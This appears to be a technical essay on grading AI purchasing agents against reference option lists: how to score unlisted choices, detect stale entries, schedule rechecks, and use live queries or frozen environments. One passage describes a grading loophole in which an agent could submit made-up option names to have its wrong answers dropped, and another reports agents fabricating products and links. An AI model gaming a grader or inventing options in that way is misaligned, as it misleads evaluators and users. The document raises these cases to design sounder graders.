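*Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat, 2015) gives three ways to handle an unjudged document and says that all three have drawbacks. A grader can count the document as irrelevant, remove it and move up the documents ranked below it, or report the range of scores that judging it could produce. For a single unlisted option, a grader can also find out whether the option was good.

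Suppose two agents face the same 100 decisions. Agent A picks the best listed option in 70, an unlisted option in 12 and a worse listed option in 18. Agent B's figures are 74, 1 and 25. For the last row of the table, suppose also that an investigation finds that eight of A's unlisted choices and B's one unlisted choice were right.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | 70% | 74% | B |
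| Leave out | 79.5% (70 of 88) | 74.7% (74 of 99) | A |
| Report a range | 70–82% | 74–75% | Undecided |
| Investigate | 78% | 75% | A |

The first two rules give opposite winners because they rest on different assumptions about the unlisted choices. Scoring these choices zero amounts to assuming they are all wrong. Leaving them out amounts to assuming they are right as often as the agent's listed choices, or 79.5% of the time for A. If both agents' unlisted choices are right equally often, A is ahead whenever that rate is above 4/11, or about 36%.

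Results from document search don't establish the likely share. In TREC-8, only 4.1% of the newly judged documents were relevant, but many of those judged came from far down a list of results, whereas an agent picks the supplier that looks best. The share also varies with the question. In TREC-COVID, 7.9% of the judged articles were at least partly relevant for a topic about hand sanitiser, compared with 77.3% for one about the immune reaction called a cytokine storm.

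Leaving unlisted choices out of the score also creates a loophole that an agent could discover in training. If A had given a made-up name in each of the 18 decisions it got wrong, the grader would have dropped those as well and scored A 70 out of 70.

Using a range avoids guessing, but here it can't rank the agents, because B's range lies inside A's. It still shows how much of each score is uncertain. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the share of unjudged results for this reason. A large difference between two systems, such as 12% against 1%, is a strong sign that the test may have been unfair to one of them. Equal shares are weaker evidence that the test was fair, since a list can be biased even when both systems have equally many unjudged results.

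The ranges in the table are also too narrow, because they assume that the marks for listed choices are correct. If one agent chooses an unlisted option that is better than everything on the list, the other agent should not get a mark for choosing the best listed option. B would lose 12 marks if all 12 of A's unlisted choices were better than the listed options and B had chosen the best listed option in each of those decisions. Allowing for this, B's range is 62–75%. A could lose one mark because of B's unlisted choice, so A's range is 69–82%.

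Similarly, in the TREC-8 test, the best run's mean average precision fell from 0.4692 to 0.4587 when the assessors added relevant documents, because the run was now missing more of them. It still ranked first.

Investigating the unlisted choices is the only rule that reduces the uncertainty, and for these two agents it means checking 13 choices. If there are hundreds, the grader can check a random sample of each agent's unlisted choices and assume the rest are right at the same rate.

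### Investigating an option step by step

Suppose an agent chose Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 October, but the August list did not include it. An investigator (a person or a program) could proceed as follows.

1. Identify exactly what the agent chose, including the seller, version and terms, and check that the list doesn't hold it under another name. An agent that chose Grok Build when the list said Cursor picked a listed option.
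2. Find dated evidence, from outside the agent's answer, that this buyer could get the option on the decision date. Anthropic's announcement of 22 September provides it for Opus 5.5.
3. Compare the option with the task's constraints. The running example simply assumes that Opus 5.5 meets the quality floor. A real investigator would need test results or a trial on some sample contracts.
4. Establish the price on the decision date and work out the cost for this buyer. For Opus 5.5, that is $1,600 a month.
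5. Compare the result with the best listed option. Opus 5 costs $2,000, so Opus 5.5 becomes the best option and the agent's score goes from 0 to 1.

If the option fails the second or third step, the agent gets zero, and the investigator records the reason. But an agent that chose a real supplier and misquoted its price should be scored on the true cost, and lose marks only under any criterion that covers misquoting. If the evidence can't settle a case, the investigator should leave it open and report a range of possible scores.

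An agent deserves credit for any valid option it finds, however obscure. Other agents should lose marks for missing that option only if it was discoverable by the standard described in the discussion of dates.

### A grader that checks the web

Investigating by hand is slow, and a program can do much of it. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, has a separate grading program for each of its 130 tasks. Many of these tasks, such as finding furniture within a budget in IKEA's current catalogue, have answers that change over time, so the benchmark stores the criteria that any correct answer must meet instead of the answers themselves.

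The grading program first uses a language model to extract the names, prices and web links from the agent's answer. It then checks each claim against the page the agent cited and scores the claim 0 or 1. The criteria form a tree, which has 50 nodes on average and 603 at most. Some criteria are critical, and a branch scores 0 if any of its critical criteria fails. Otherwise, the branch scores the average of its other criteria, or 1 if it has no others. For an unlisted supplier, the critical criteria would be that it was available on the decision date and that it meets the task's constraints.

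To measure how reliable these programs are, the researchers had a human evaluator repeat 720 of the programs' checks across 15 tasks. The evaluator and the programs disagreed on 35 checks and agreed on the other 95.1%. An experienced developer of the grading programs reviewed the 35 with the evaluator and concluded that the evaluator had been wrong in 27. Of the other eight disagreements, three arose because the program was too strict or too lenient, four because the evidence was in a collapsed section of a web page that the program couldn't access, and one because two cited sources gave different years. Leaving out that last case, the researchers count seven errors in 720 checks and put the programs' accuracy at 99.03%.

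That figure is probably a little high. Nobody re-examined the 685 checks on which the person and the program agreed, so any mistakes they shared went uncounted. Only one person repeated the checks, and a developer of the programs helped settle the disagreements. Even so, the comparison suggests a program can check specific facts about an option at least as accurately as a tired person.

A program that checks claims against their cited sources would need three changes before it could investigate old decisions. First, the test software should save a copy of each page the agent opens, because the program reads cited pages at grading time, when prices may have changed. Second, the program should require the seller's own page as the source for a price. It currently accepts a claim if at least one cited source supports it, so an outdated page on a reseller's site could confirm a wrong figure. Third,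 it would need a separate search to confirm that nothing better was available, which is much harder than confirming that an option meets the criteria.

### Human review and admission to the list

Human reviewers are most useful where the program's check is inconclusive, and where a new option would become the best on the list and so change every agent's marks. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the evaluator in *Mind2Web 2* did, and they may disagree on matters of judgment.

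Parry and colleagues had eight academics rejudge documents from the 2019 TREC competition, with two new judges per topic. Agreement, measured by overlap, was only 0.15, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 in three earlier studies. The overall ranking of systems stayed similar, with a tau of 0.897, but some systems fell sharply. The topics had no description of what the searcher wanted, so the judges had to interpret them.

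Two reviewers who look up a price for a given date should get the same answer, but they could easily disagree about whether a model reviews contracts well enough. Before anyone investigates, the company should therefore write down the minimum quality it will accept, preferably as a pass-or-fail test.

When an option passes the investigation, the keepers add it to the list with its dates and sources, and the grader rescores every agent that faced the decision. If only the agent that found the option got credit, the others' scores would still be based on the wrong best price. Skipping the investigation would be worse, because adding options directly from agents' answers could put false entries on the list, as can happen with an evolving rubric.

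### Options that don't exist

Agents invent some of the unlisted options they return. Language models can produce a plausible product name or price without looking anything up, and they sometimes fabricate the links they cite. In one *Mind2Web 2* task that required an Amazon purchase link, an agent made up the link without visiting the site.

A broken link doesn't prove that the agent invented the option. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, found the correct page for a fellowship and then reported a link that was wrong by a few words. Links also expire, so one that fails on the grading date may have worked on the decision date. The investigator should search for the option by name before rejecting it. If the search finds nothing, the seller's catalogue or price list for the decision date may show whether the option existed.

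If an invented option scores zero, it gets nearly the same mark as a poor but real one, which a company could at least use. A rubric can separate the two by giving invented options a negative weight. The grader should apply this penalty only when there is good evidence that the option was invented, because penalizing every option the grader failed to find would most affect agents that find obscure ones.

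### Whose finds to investigate

Investigating unlisted choices can bias a comparison between agents. Suppose two agents each make ten unlisted choices in 100 decisions, and six of each agent's ten are right. If a developer investigates only its own agent's choices and leaves the other's at zero, its agent gains a six-point lead without being any better. This can happen unintentionally, because people naturally look harder into a low score when they expected a high one.

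When Voorhees and colleagues reopened TREC-8, they recognised that adding judgments for documents from only a few runs risks favouring those runs. They therefore pooled 52 old runs with their five new ones, and the assessors didn't know which system had returned a document. People who investigate unlisted options can likewise cover every agent in the comparison, hide the agents' names and spend the same time on each case.

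Even then, the list will favour the agents whose finds helped to build it. A later agent may discover options that nobody has investigated, and those get zero unless the grader investigates them. Voorhees and colleagues describe how search researchers check for this bias. They remove the relevant documents that only one team contributed, then measure how far that team's score falls. With an option list, the grader would remove the entries that only agent A found and rescore A. A large fall means that a new agent of similar ability would probably get too low a mark.

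Investigating only unlisted choices can also raise an agent's score but never lower it, because those choices start with a mark of zero. Agent B's 74 correct answers were marked correct because they match the list, but some of those options may have been withdrawn or risen in price since the list was made. A fair investigation would also put a random sample of the listed choices through the same steps.

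## Detecting staleness and deciding when to refresh

Investigating an agent's answer reveals an error in the list only after the error has affected a score. The list's maintainers can find many errors sooner by checking the list itself. Rechecking its entries finds obsolete options, but finding missing ones requires a separate search beyond the list.

No one seems to have tested maintenance methods on reference option sets. The closest working procedures come from benchmarks for web agents, and the mathematics comes from research on how search engines keep their copies of web pages up to date.

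### Rechecking the entries on the list

*WebCanvas* (2024), by Pan, Kong and colleagues, describes an early system for automatically rechecking tasks. They built Mind2Web-Live, a set of 542 tasks for agents on live websites, from the older Mind2Web collection. When people first worked through each task, software recorded every step, including the type of action, the element on the page and any value entered. A program replays these steps on a schedule and reports any that no longer work, and a person then repairs or deletes the task. Over three months, 7 tasks expired and the recorded steps for another 11 changed, together 3.3% of the set. The upkeep took about half as much human work per task as the original recording.

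An option list with prices would probably need more repairs than the tasks Pan and colleagues used, because they left out tasks that mentioned specific dates or times. Where they could, they also judged an agent's progress by the web addresses it reached, because these survive layout changes better than buttons and menus do. Of the 780 older tasks they started from, 96 (12%) had expired in about a year.

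*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check for replays that fail. The benchmark tests whether web agents can use a person's browsing history to interpret vague requests, such as a request for a book in the user's usual genre. Each request has several recorded visits, usually five to eight, that end at different items. Before each round of testing, a program replays these visits on the live website. The request stays in the benchmark if at least three replays reach the page where the original visit ended. This step takes little compute because it doesn't use a language model.

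If fewer than three replays succeed, the cause may be only a change in the website's layout, so a language model gets the request with the target spelled out and checks whether an agent could still complete it by another route. If not, the researchers try to substitute a new target, such as another product that fits the same preference, and exclude the request if no substitute works.

Keepers of an option list could also run the quicker check first and the slower one only when it fails, but they would need stricter tests. If three of eight replays succeed, the website still works, but the other five products may be gone, so every entry needs its own check. Reaching a product's page doesn't confirm its price, so the program should also compare the price and conditions on the page with the entry. When an option is gone, the keepers should close its entry with a date rather than overwrite it.

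In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) chose manual checks for their benchmark, KNOWS. It has 110 tasks in which agents research a subject on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. They tried to write tasks whose answers don't depend on the date or on any single website. They also listed 23 web addresses and 20 tasks for which the grading programs rely on reference data taken from websites, and promised to check these by hand at regular intervals. Users can report outdated tasks in the meantime. Because they put reliability ahead of convenience, they plan to run automatic checks alongside the manual ones and switch only if the automatic checks prove consistently accurate. The paper has no results from these checks yet.

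Showing that an automatic check is accurate could take a long time, because pages have to change before anyone can see whether the program notices. Suppose that 5% of the 23 pages change in a way that matters each month. A year of parallel checks would then cover about 14 changes. Even if the program caught all 14, its true miss rate could be as high as 19%, at the 95% confidence level. Maintainers could get an answer sooner by also testing the program on copies of pages with altered prices.

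### Estimating how many options are missing

Rechecking the list can't find missing options, but if agents start to choose unlisted options more often, the market may have changed since the list date. Small changes in this share are weak evidence. If 2% of choices are usually unlisted, a batch of 100 decisions would include five or more unlisted choices by chance about one time in 20, but nine or more almost never.

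The share of unlisted choices can also rise when the market hasn't changed, for instance if a developer switches to an agent that searches more widely or makes up more products. Maintainers should therefore follow the same agent over time and count only the unlisted choices they have checked and found valid. A steady share doesn't prove that the list is complete, either. Agents trained on a stale list may have stopped looking for new options, and agents that all use the same old catalogue won't find any.

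Two independent searches give a more direct estimate. Ecologists count wild animals in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one search finds 12 suitable options and another finds 10, with 8 in common. Together they have found 14. The second search found 8 of the 12 options in the first, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the options that exist, then its 10 options are two-thirds of the total, which must be 15:

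estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

The estimate is that both searches missed one option, but this is rough because the numbers are so small. With 7 options in common instead of 8, the searches would have found 15 of an estimated 17 options. With 9 in common, they would have found 13 of an estimated 13.3.

The estimate is too low when the searches share sources. Suppose a market has 20 suppliers, 12 of which appear in an online directory, and both searchers use only that directory. One finds 10 suppliers and the other finds 6, with 5 in common, so together they have found 11. The formula gives a total of 12 (10 × 6 ÷ 5), which is the number of suppliers in the directory. The searchers would conclude that they had missed one supplier when they had missed nine.

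The same thing happens, less severely, when some products are much better known than others, because both searches tend to find the famous ones. Two runs of the same language model with the same search engine are therefore a poor pair. A better pair might be an agent that searches the web and an experienced buyer who asks colleagues and suppliers. Even then, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum, provided the searchers have matched names carefully. If they count a renamed product as two, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

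### How often to recheck an entry

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how the accuracy of a stored copy depends on how often someone updates it. Suppose an entry has change rate r, and the keepers check it every T months and correct any error. At a time t after a check, the chance that the entry is still correct is exp(−rt). Averaging this over the whole interval between checks gives the expected freshness, which is the share of the time that the entry is correct:

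expected freshness = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ exp(−rt) dt = (1 − exp(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

The table applies the formula to an entry that changes once a month on average.

| Time between checks | rT | Share of the time the entry is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 32% |
| 1 month | 1 | 63% |
| 1 week (a quarter of a month) | 0.25 | 88% |
| 1 day | 0.033 | 98% |

If an entry changes once a month on average and its maintainers check it at even monthly intervals, it will be correct only 63% of the time. Changes come at irregular times, with none in some months and several in others, and each one goes unnoticed until the next check. If the maintainers made the same number of checks at random times, the entry would be correct only 50% of the time. To keep it correct 80% of the time, they have to check it about twice as often as it changes.

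Most options change much more slowly than this. Monthly checks keep an entry with a half-life of 12 months correct 97% of the time. A list of eight such entries is entirely correct 80% of the time, calculated by replacing r in the formula with the combined change rate nr.

The formula also works for new options if each search finds everything released since the previous search. When a suitable new option appears every six months on average, monthly searches keep the list complete 92% of the time, and quarterly searches 79%.

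These results assume that changes occur at random and at a steady rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this assumption by copying about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes were close to what random changes would produce. Products are likely to fit this pattern less well, since OpenAI, for example, has shut products down in groups.

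With a bitemporal table, the grader can correct old scores when maintainers discover a change late. Frequent checks therefore matter most when scores are used immediately, as in training.

### Dividing a fixed number of checks

Keepers with limited time have to decide how often to check each entry. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking every entry equally often gives higher average freshness than checking each in proportion to its change rate, unless all the rates are the same.

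One of their examples has five entries that change between one and five times a day, and a budget of five checks a day. The arithmetic is the same if the unit is months instead of days. The table shows how many checks each entry gets under three policies, and the last row gives the freshness calculated from the formula.

| Changes per month | Even checks | Proportional checks | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
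| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.67 | 0 |
| **Average freshness** | **36.5%** | **31.7%** | **37.4%** |

The best division of checks gives the most volatile entry none. A simpler example with two entries shows why. One changes once a month and the other nine times a month, at unknown moments, and the keepers can make only one check. If they check the slow entry in the middle of the month, there is a 50% chance that it has already changed, and a correction would then last for the remaining half of the month, so the expected gain is a quarter of a month of accuracy. The same reasoning gives a gain of only 1/36 of a month for the fast entry, because its next change soon makes the correction outdated.

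An entry that nobody checks would almost always be wrong, so the maintainers shouldn't leave it on the list as it is. They could refresh it automatically every day, or have the grader look up the price when needed.

In the five-entry example, the best division of checks beats checking every entry equally often by less than one percentage point. Maintainers who don't know the change rates would therefore do almost as well by checking all entries equally often, and could do worse by guessing that entries that change often need the most checks.

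The best division of checks also depends on what the keepers want to minimise. An entry that went wrong yesterday lowers freshness as much as one that went wrong last year. If errors grow over time, as they may with a price that keeps rising, age (how long an entry has been out of date) is a better measure. To minimise average age, Cho and Garcia-Molina's five entries should be checked almost equally, with between 0.84 and 1.09 checks each and the most for the most volatile entry.

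### Weighting entries by harm

So far, an error in one entry has counted as much as an error in any other. Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, give each web page a weight, based for example on how often people request it. For an option list, the weight w could be the harm that a wrong entry does to scores. The best number of checks for an entry is then:

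checks per month = k × √(w × r) − r

The keepers choose k so that the checks add up to their budget. If the formula gives zero or less for an entry, that entry gets no checks, and the keepers recalculate k for the others. An entry gets none when its weight divided by its change rate is too low, so an entry that changes often can still get checks if errors in it do enough harm.

Suppose a list has a steady entry that changes once a month and a volatile one that changes four times a month, and its maintainers can make one check a month. The steady entry has a weight of 1.

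| Weight of the volatile entry | Checks per month, steady entry | Checks per month, volatile entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the volatile entry gets no checks, but it gets all of them if an error in it does nine times as much harm. The formula assumes checks happen at random times, but Azar and colleagues also show how to turn its results into a regular cycle. In their experiments, this cycle achieved 99% of the best possible result.

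In the running example, the price of Claude Opus 5.5 should have a much higher weight than the cost of manual review. Once Opus 5.5 is on the list at $1,600 a month, an error in its price affects every agent's score. A $100 error in the cost of manual review affects only agents that chose manual review, because that cost would have to fall by 47%, from $3,000 to below $1,600, to change which option was best. The weight should also be higher for entries that the grader uses in many decisions, and for lists whose scores feed into training.

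### Fixed schedules and event triggers

A fixed schedule is simple, but most of its checks find nothing new. Giving each entry its own schedule also makes the workload uneven. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) points out that a system that visits each web page at its own fixed rate needs enough capacity for its busiest moments. The alternative is to check an entry when some event suggests it has changed.

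For known products, the most direct trigger for a refresh is a price feed, a stream of current prices that a program can read. It can show a price change within minutes, but it may omit discounts or conditions, and it covers only the products that someone has connected to it.

Release notes and company announcements are slower to process, because a person or a language model has to read them. Unlike a price feed, they also reveal new options, at least from companies the keepers already follow. They are less reliable for bad news, because a company usually publicises a launch widely but may mention a coming price rise only in a footnote.

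Laws and many shutdowns take effect on known dates, so maintainers can enter the changes in advance. They still need to confirm each change on the day because plans can change, as they did with Anthropic's price rise for Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's cutoff of Cursor.

Triggers and schedules work best together. Suppose an entry changes once a month on average, and a trigger catches 80% of the changes at once. The other 20% wait for a scheduled check, so r in the freshness formula falls from 1 to 0.2. With monthly checks, the formula then gives an entry that is correct 91% of the time, up from 63% without the trigger. The true figure is slightly higher, because a check prompted by one change also corrects any earlier change that the trigger missed.

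The schedule also guards against triggers that stop working. If a price feed breaks, the keepers receive no alerts, just as they would if no prices had changed.

### A schedule for the running example

The keepers of the August list might have adopted the following schedule.

| What to check | Regular check | Event that prompts an extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Price, conditions and availability of Claude Opus 5 | Weekly, by a program | Anthropic announces a price change or retirement |
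| Cost and availability of the in-house model | Monthly, by asking the team that runs it | The team plans an upgrade or shutdown |
| Cost of manual review | Every six months | Pay or staffing changes |
| New models from known companies | Weekly, by reading release notes | A company announces a launch |
| New options from anyone else | Two independent searches every three months | An agent's unlisted choice passes an investigation |
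| Announced price changes, shutdowns and laws | On the day each takes effect | The company or government changes the date |

The check intervals are judgments, since nobody has measured how often these options change. If Opus 5 has a half-life of 12 months, monthly checks would keep its entry correct 97% of the time. Weekly checks are still worthwhile because they are easy to automate and an error in the cheapest entry affects every score. A person has to check the in-house model because its costs don't appear on any public website. Manual review is checked least often because its cost is furthest from the best.

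In this case, the weekly reading of release notes would have mattered most. Opus 5.5 went on sale on 22 September, 13 days before the agent's decision. Keepers who read the release notes every Monday would have found it on 28 September and had a week to test whether it met the company's quality floor. A search every 30 days would have had a 43% chance of falling within those 13 days, and a search every 90 days a 14% chance.

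### How developers maintain benchmarks in practice

Few developers seem to work to a schedule of this kind. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

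The developers knew that benchmarks go out of date. One described how bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic had recently become common online, which changed the kind of harmful content that a benchmark should cover. But updating benchmarks takes time and money, and the developers saw little reward for it. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it. Another said that an update would require new data, which was hard to obtain in his field.

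The developers who worked in industry said their companies' internal evaluations draw on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and one described these evaluations as constantly adapting. Li and colleagues argue that public benchmarks lack this feedback, so the people who maintain them have no reason to update them and no way to tell when they should. They suggest that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect information on how people use benchmarks and pass it on to the benchmarks' developers.

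Five interviews can't show how common neglect is, especially since the researchers recruited mainly through their own professional network and social media posts. The participants were describing their own work and may have wanted to appear competent, which would tend to make maintenance look better than it is. None of them discussed option lists. A company that grades its own purchasing agent has a stronger reason to keep its list current, since it pays for the agent's mistakes. A public benchmark of purchasing decisions would probably lack that feedback, as the safety benchmarks do.

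The developer who did update his benchmark estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset he published. He was mainly concerned that AI companies would train their models on the published questions, but an expiration date would also suit an option list. If eight entries each have a half-life of 12 months, the chance that all are still correct falls to 50% after about six weeks, even if no new options appear. The list's maintainers could set the grader to stop scoring decisions made after the expiration date until someone has rechecked the list.

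## Generating the list at grading time, or freezing the environment

A stored list is out of date after each change until someone updates it, however often it is checked. Two designs avoid this delay. The grader can store a query instead of the list and run it at grading time to find what the options were. Or the developer can freeze the environment, so that the agent acts in a stored copy of the websites, catalogues or tools that always matches the list. Researchers have built both kinds of system for financial questions, web research and simulated shopping, but nobody seems to have tested either on reference option sets specifically.

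### A program in place of a stored answer

The best example of a stored query is in *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a benchmark for agents that look up financial facts. One question asks for the closing price of Beijing Automotive's Hong Kong shares on the latest trading day. The question's wording never changes, and the benchmark stores it with a short program and a matching rule. The program requests the share's price history from a professional data service, selects the most recent row, takes the closing price and formats it. The matching rule sets how closely an agent's answer must agree with the result. Small rounding differences can pass, but reporting a rise as a fall always fails.

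A daily job updates the dates in each program's request, runs the program and saves the answers in a dated file that nobody edits afterwards. The file also records the unrounded value, the period it covers and the exact request. No person or language model takes part. A language model helped select and word the questions, but the programs supplied the answers.

If the service has no data for a question, such as one about large private trades when none took place, that question is dropped from the day's test. Every remaining question must have an answer in the file with no error attached, or the whole scoring run fails. The grader never uses an older value instead.

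### How fast the answers changed

Wang and colleagues compared the files for 14, 15 and 16 September 2026, using the 109 questions that had answers on all three days. The answer changed at least once for 76 of them (70%). When they graded each day's answers against the next day's file, the answers from the 14th failed on 66 questions and those from the 15th failed on 68. An agent that had memorised a leaked copy of the answers would have lost about 60% of its marks within a day.

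Four answers from 14 September failed on the 15th and were correct again on the 16th. In three cases the value had returned to what it was on the 14th. In the fourth, a share's daily price change went from −0.01 to 0.005 to −0.005 Hong Kong dollars, and rounding made the last figure match the first. An outdated entry in an option list can become correct again in the same way, for instance when a temporary discount ends. The grader therefore needs the correct value for each date, because a permanent "out of date" label could become wrong.

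These percentages don't carry over to option lists. Wang and colleagues chose questions whose answers they expected to change daily, and 81 of the 109 were about market prices, trading volumes or valuations. Of those 81 answers, 71 changed, compared with five of the other 28. Most suppliers' prices change far less often than share prices.

### Three clocks

A query can run today and still return an old fact. Wang and colleagues distinguish three dates, which they call clocks:

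- The benchmark date is the day for which the grader wants an answer.
- The request cutoff is the last day that the program's request covers.
- The observation period is the day or period that the returned figure describes.

For US shares, a benchmark date of Monday 14 September had a cutoff of Friday 11 September, the last completed trading session. For one Hong Kong share, the request covered 16 September, but the service returned the trading volume for the 15th. For a Chinese deposit rate, the requested date moved forward every day, but the service kept returning 1.30%, the rate observed on 15 January.

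An old observation isn't necessarily an error. Of the 33 questions whose answers never changed, 17 had a new observation with the same rounded value, and 16 had no new observation.

For an option list, the benchmark date would be the decision date. Suppose a grader asks a price service for Claude Opus 5's prices on 5 October and receives $5 and $25, observed on 31 August. Either the prices have stayed the same or the service has stopped checking, and the grader can't tell which from the prices alone. Maintainers should store the observation date with every price and set a maximum age for each kind of entry.

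### From one answer to a set of options

A LiveSearch program returns a single value, so it is an inference that the design could be extended to option sets. The query would need a catalogue to search, filters for the task's constraints and a way to rank the remaining options. For the running example, it could work as follows.

1. Take every option in the catalogue that this company could have bought on the decision date.
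2. Remove those that fall below the quality floor or break another constraint.
3. Calculate the monthly cost of each remaining option for this company's token volumes.
4. Sort the options by cost and save the whole result with its date.

The table shows the result for two decision dates, under the same assumptions about quality as before.

| Option in the catalogue | Monthly cost | Rank on 5 October | Rank on 20 October |
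|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $800 (introductory) | Removed, not yet on sale | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,600 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $2,000 | 2 | 3 |
| In-house model | $2,400 | 3 | 4 |
| Manual review | $3,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $800 | Removed, below the quality floor | Removed, below the quality floor |

The query is the same on both dates, so nobody has to edit the list when Argon goes on sale, provided the catalogue includes it. If the catalogue holds only current prices, the test software must run the query when the agent commits to its choice and save the result. LiveSearch likewise scores old runs against the saved file instead of requesting historical data from the service.

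Missing data are harder to notice in an option set than in a single answer. If the service failed to return the one price a question asked for, the answer would be empty and the run would stop. If it failed to return Opus 5.5, the query would still produce three plausible options with Opus 5 at the top, the same mistake as in the August list. The grader can compare each result with the previous one and stop if an option has disappeared without a recorded withdrawal. This check can't catch a new option that the service has never returned.

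*ComboShoppingBench*, by Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese retailer JD.com, already generates and ranks options this way for part of its grading. Agents must fill a basket with products that work together and apply the best combination from five or six discount coupons, some of which exclude one another. Once the agent has chosen, a program finds the lowest total that any permitted combination of coupons would give for that basket and compares the agent's total with it. Six coupons allow at most 64 combinations, so the program can check them all. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the best combination in 94.2% of tasks when it could reason at length before answering, and in 39.2% when it could not.

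There are too many possible baskets to search this way. If a request calls for four kinds of product and the catalogue has 100 suitable products of each kind, there are 100 million possible baskets. Li and colleagues therefore accept any basket that meets the request, follows the stores' rules and fits the budget, rather than searching for the best one. When the budget is "around 300 yuan", a suitable basket passes at either 255 or 345 yuan. The grader can calculate regret for the choice of coupons but not for the choice of basket.

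This still removes a common source of false penalties. To make sure each task has a solution, an agent first assembles a workable basket, and other programs build the coupons, budget and request around it. The grader never uses that basket as an answer key, so the agent being graded can pass with completely different products.

### What a query can't find

A query returns only the kinds of option that its author foresaw. A search of a catalogue of language models will never return a law firm, a member of staff or a decision to wait a month. If an agent proposed one of these, the grader would still have to investigate it as an unlisted option.

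The query also needs structured data, facts in fixed fields that a program can read. A language model's price fits into such a field but its ability to review contracts doesn't, so someone has to test each new model before the query can apply the quality floor. The small firm that gives quotes only by phone wouldn't be in the catalogue. LiveSearch similarly covers shares, funds and economic statistics, but leaves out foreign exchange, commodities and insurance because its data service handles them poorly.

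Whoever runs the query also depends on the data provider. If the provider records a wrong price, the grader will repeat the error for every agent until someone notices. The provider can also restrict access. LiveSearch uses a proprietary service that outside researchers can't call freely, so they can check scores against the saved answers but can't easily rerun the programs. Wang and colleagues say the approach would work in any field with a stable data interface, but they tested it only in finance.

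A provider's figures may also differ from what the agent can see. In LiveSearch, the agents used ordinary web search, and some reported a yield of 1.247% for two-year Chinese government bonds, taken from an aggregator, when the official figure was 1.2439%. Those agents were wrong because they hadn't checked the issuing source. In a purchase, though, the agent could be right. If the grader's service holds list prices and the seller's website offers a discount, the website shows what the company would pay.

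### Freezing the world the agent works in

A developer can also freeze the environment. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, did this for general web research in *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), which set agents 89 tasks, such as finding a statistic or compiling a dataset. For each task, FutureSearch's software ran many searches in advance and stored the pages it found. The typical number of pages per task ranged from about 10,000 for checking a claim to 111,000 for gathering evidence. The benchmark has since grown to 169 tasks, according to *evals*, FutureSearch's results page.

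The agents reach these pages through a system called RetroSearch. When an agent searches, RetroSearch sends the same query to a live Google search service, discards any result it has no stored page for, and writes new summaries of the rest from the stored text. The results look like those of an ordinary search to the agent.

Bosse and colleagues ran agents built on 11 models on the live web and in the frozen copy. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.39 on the live web and 0.35 in the copy, and nine of the 11 agents did worse in the copy. The rankings were similar. Of the 55 pairs of agents, five changed order and one became a tie, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.80. Some individual changes were large for a benchmark on which the best agent scored 0.51. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning fell from 0.48 to 0.39. Missing pages may explain part of the difference,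 and chance probably explains some of it too, because each task was run only twice.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) froze both a collection of documents and the tools for searching it. The researchers started with 1,266 difficult questions from an earlier benchmark and looked for web pages that supported each known answer. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking these pages. The researchers then added misleading pages from related web searches. The final version has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

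On a frozen set of documents, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a keyword search tool and 70.1% with a neural one. With Google Search on the live web, it scored 59.9%. The model and documents were the same in both frozen tests, so the 14-point difference came from the search tool. To get repeatable scores, a developer therefore has to freeze the search tool as well as the pages.

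ComboShoppingBench is closer to an option set, because the frozen entries are things an agent can buy. Li and colleagues stored about 4.3 million online products and 341,000 items from 5,171 takeaway and local delivery stores, along with prices, delivery fees and minimum order values. They tested 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning, on 291 tasks, and the best configuration completed 61.2%. To pass, an agent had to meet every part of the request, follow the coupon and budget rules, and explain the purchase clearly and accurately.

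### What freezing gains

In a frozen environment, changes in the outside world can't make the list stale. If the developer in the running example had copied every seller's pages on 31 August and told the agent that this was the date, Opus 5 would remain the right choice however long the test stayed in use. *WebMall* (2025), a comparison-shopping benchmark, limits agents to four fixed shops for this reason. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers a free search service over fixed collections of web pages, so that changes to the web can't affect the results.

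Freezing also lets the developer control what the agent can find, for example by keeping pages that contain the test's answers out of the frozen copy. An agent searching the live web may come across such pages. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general knowledge test, had leaked on a single website.

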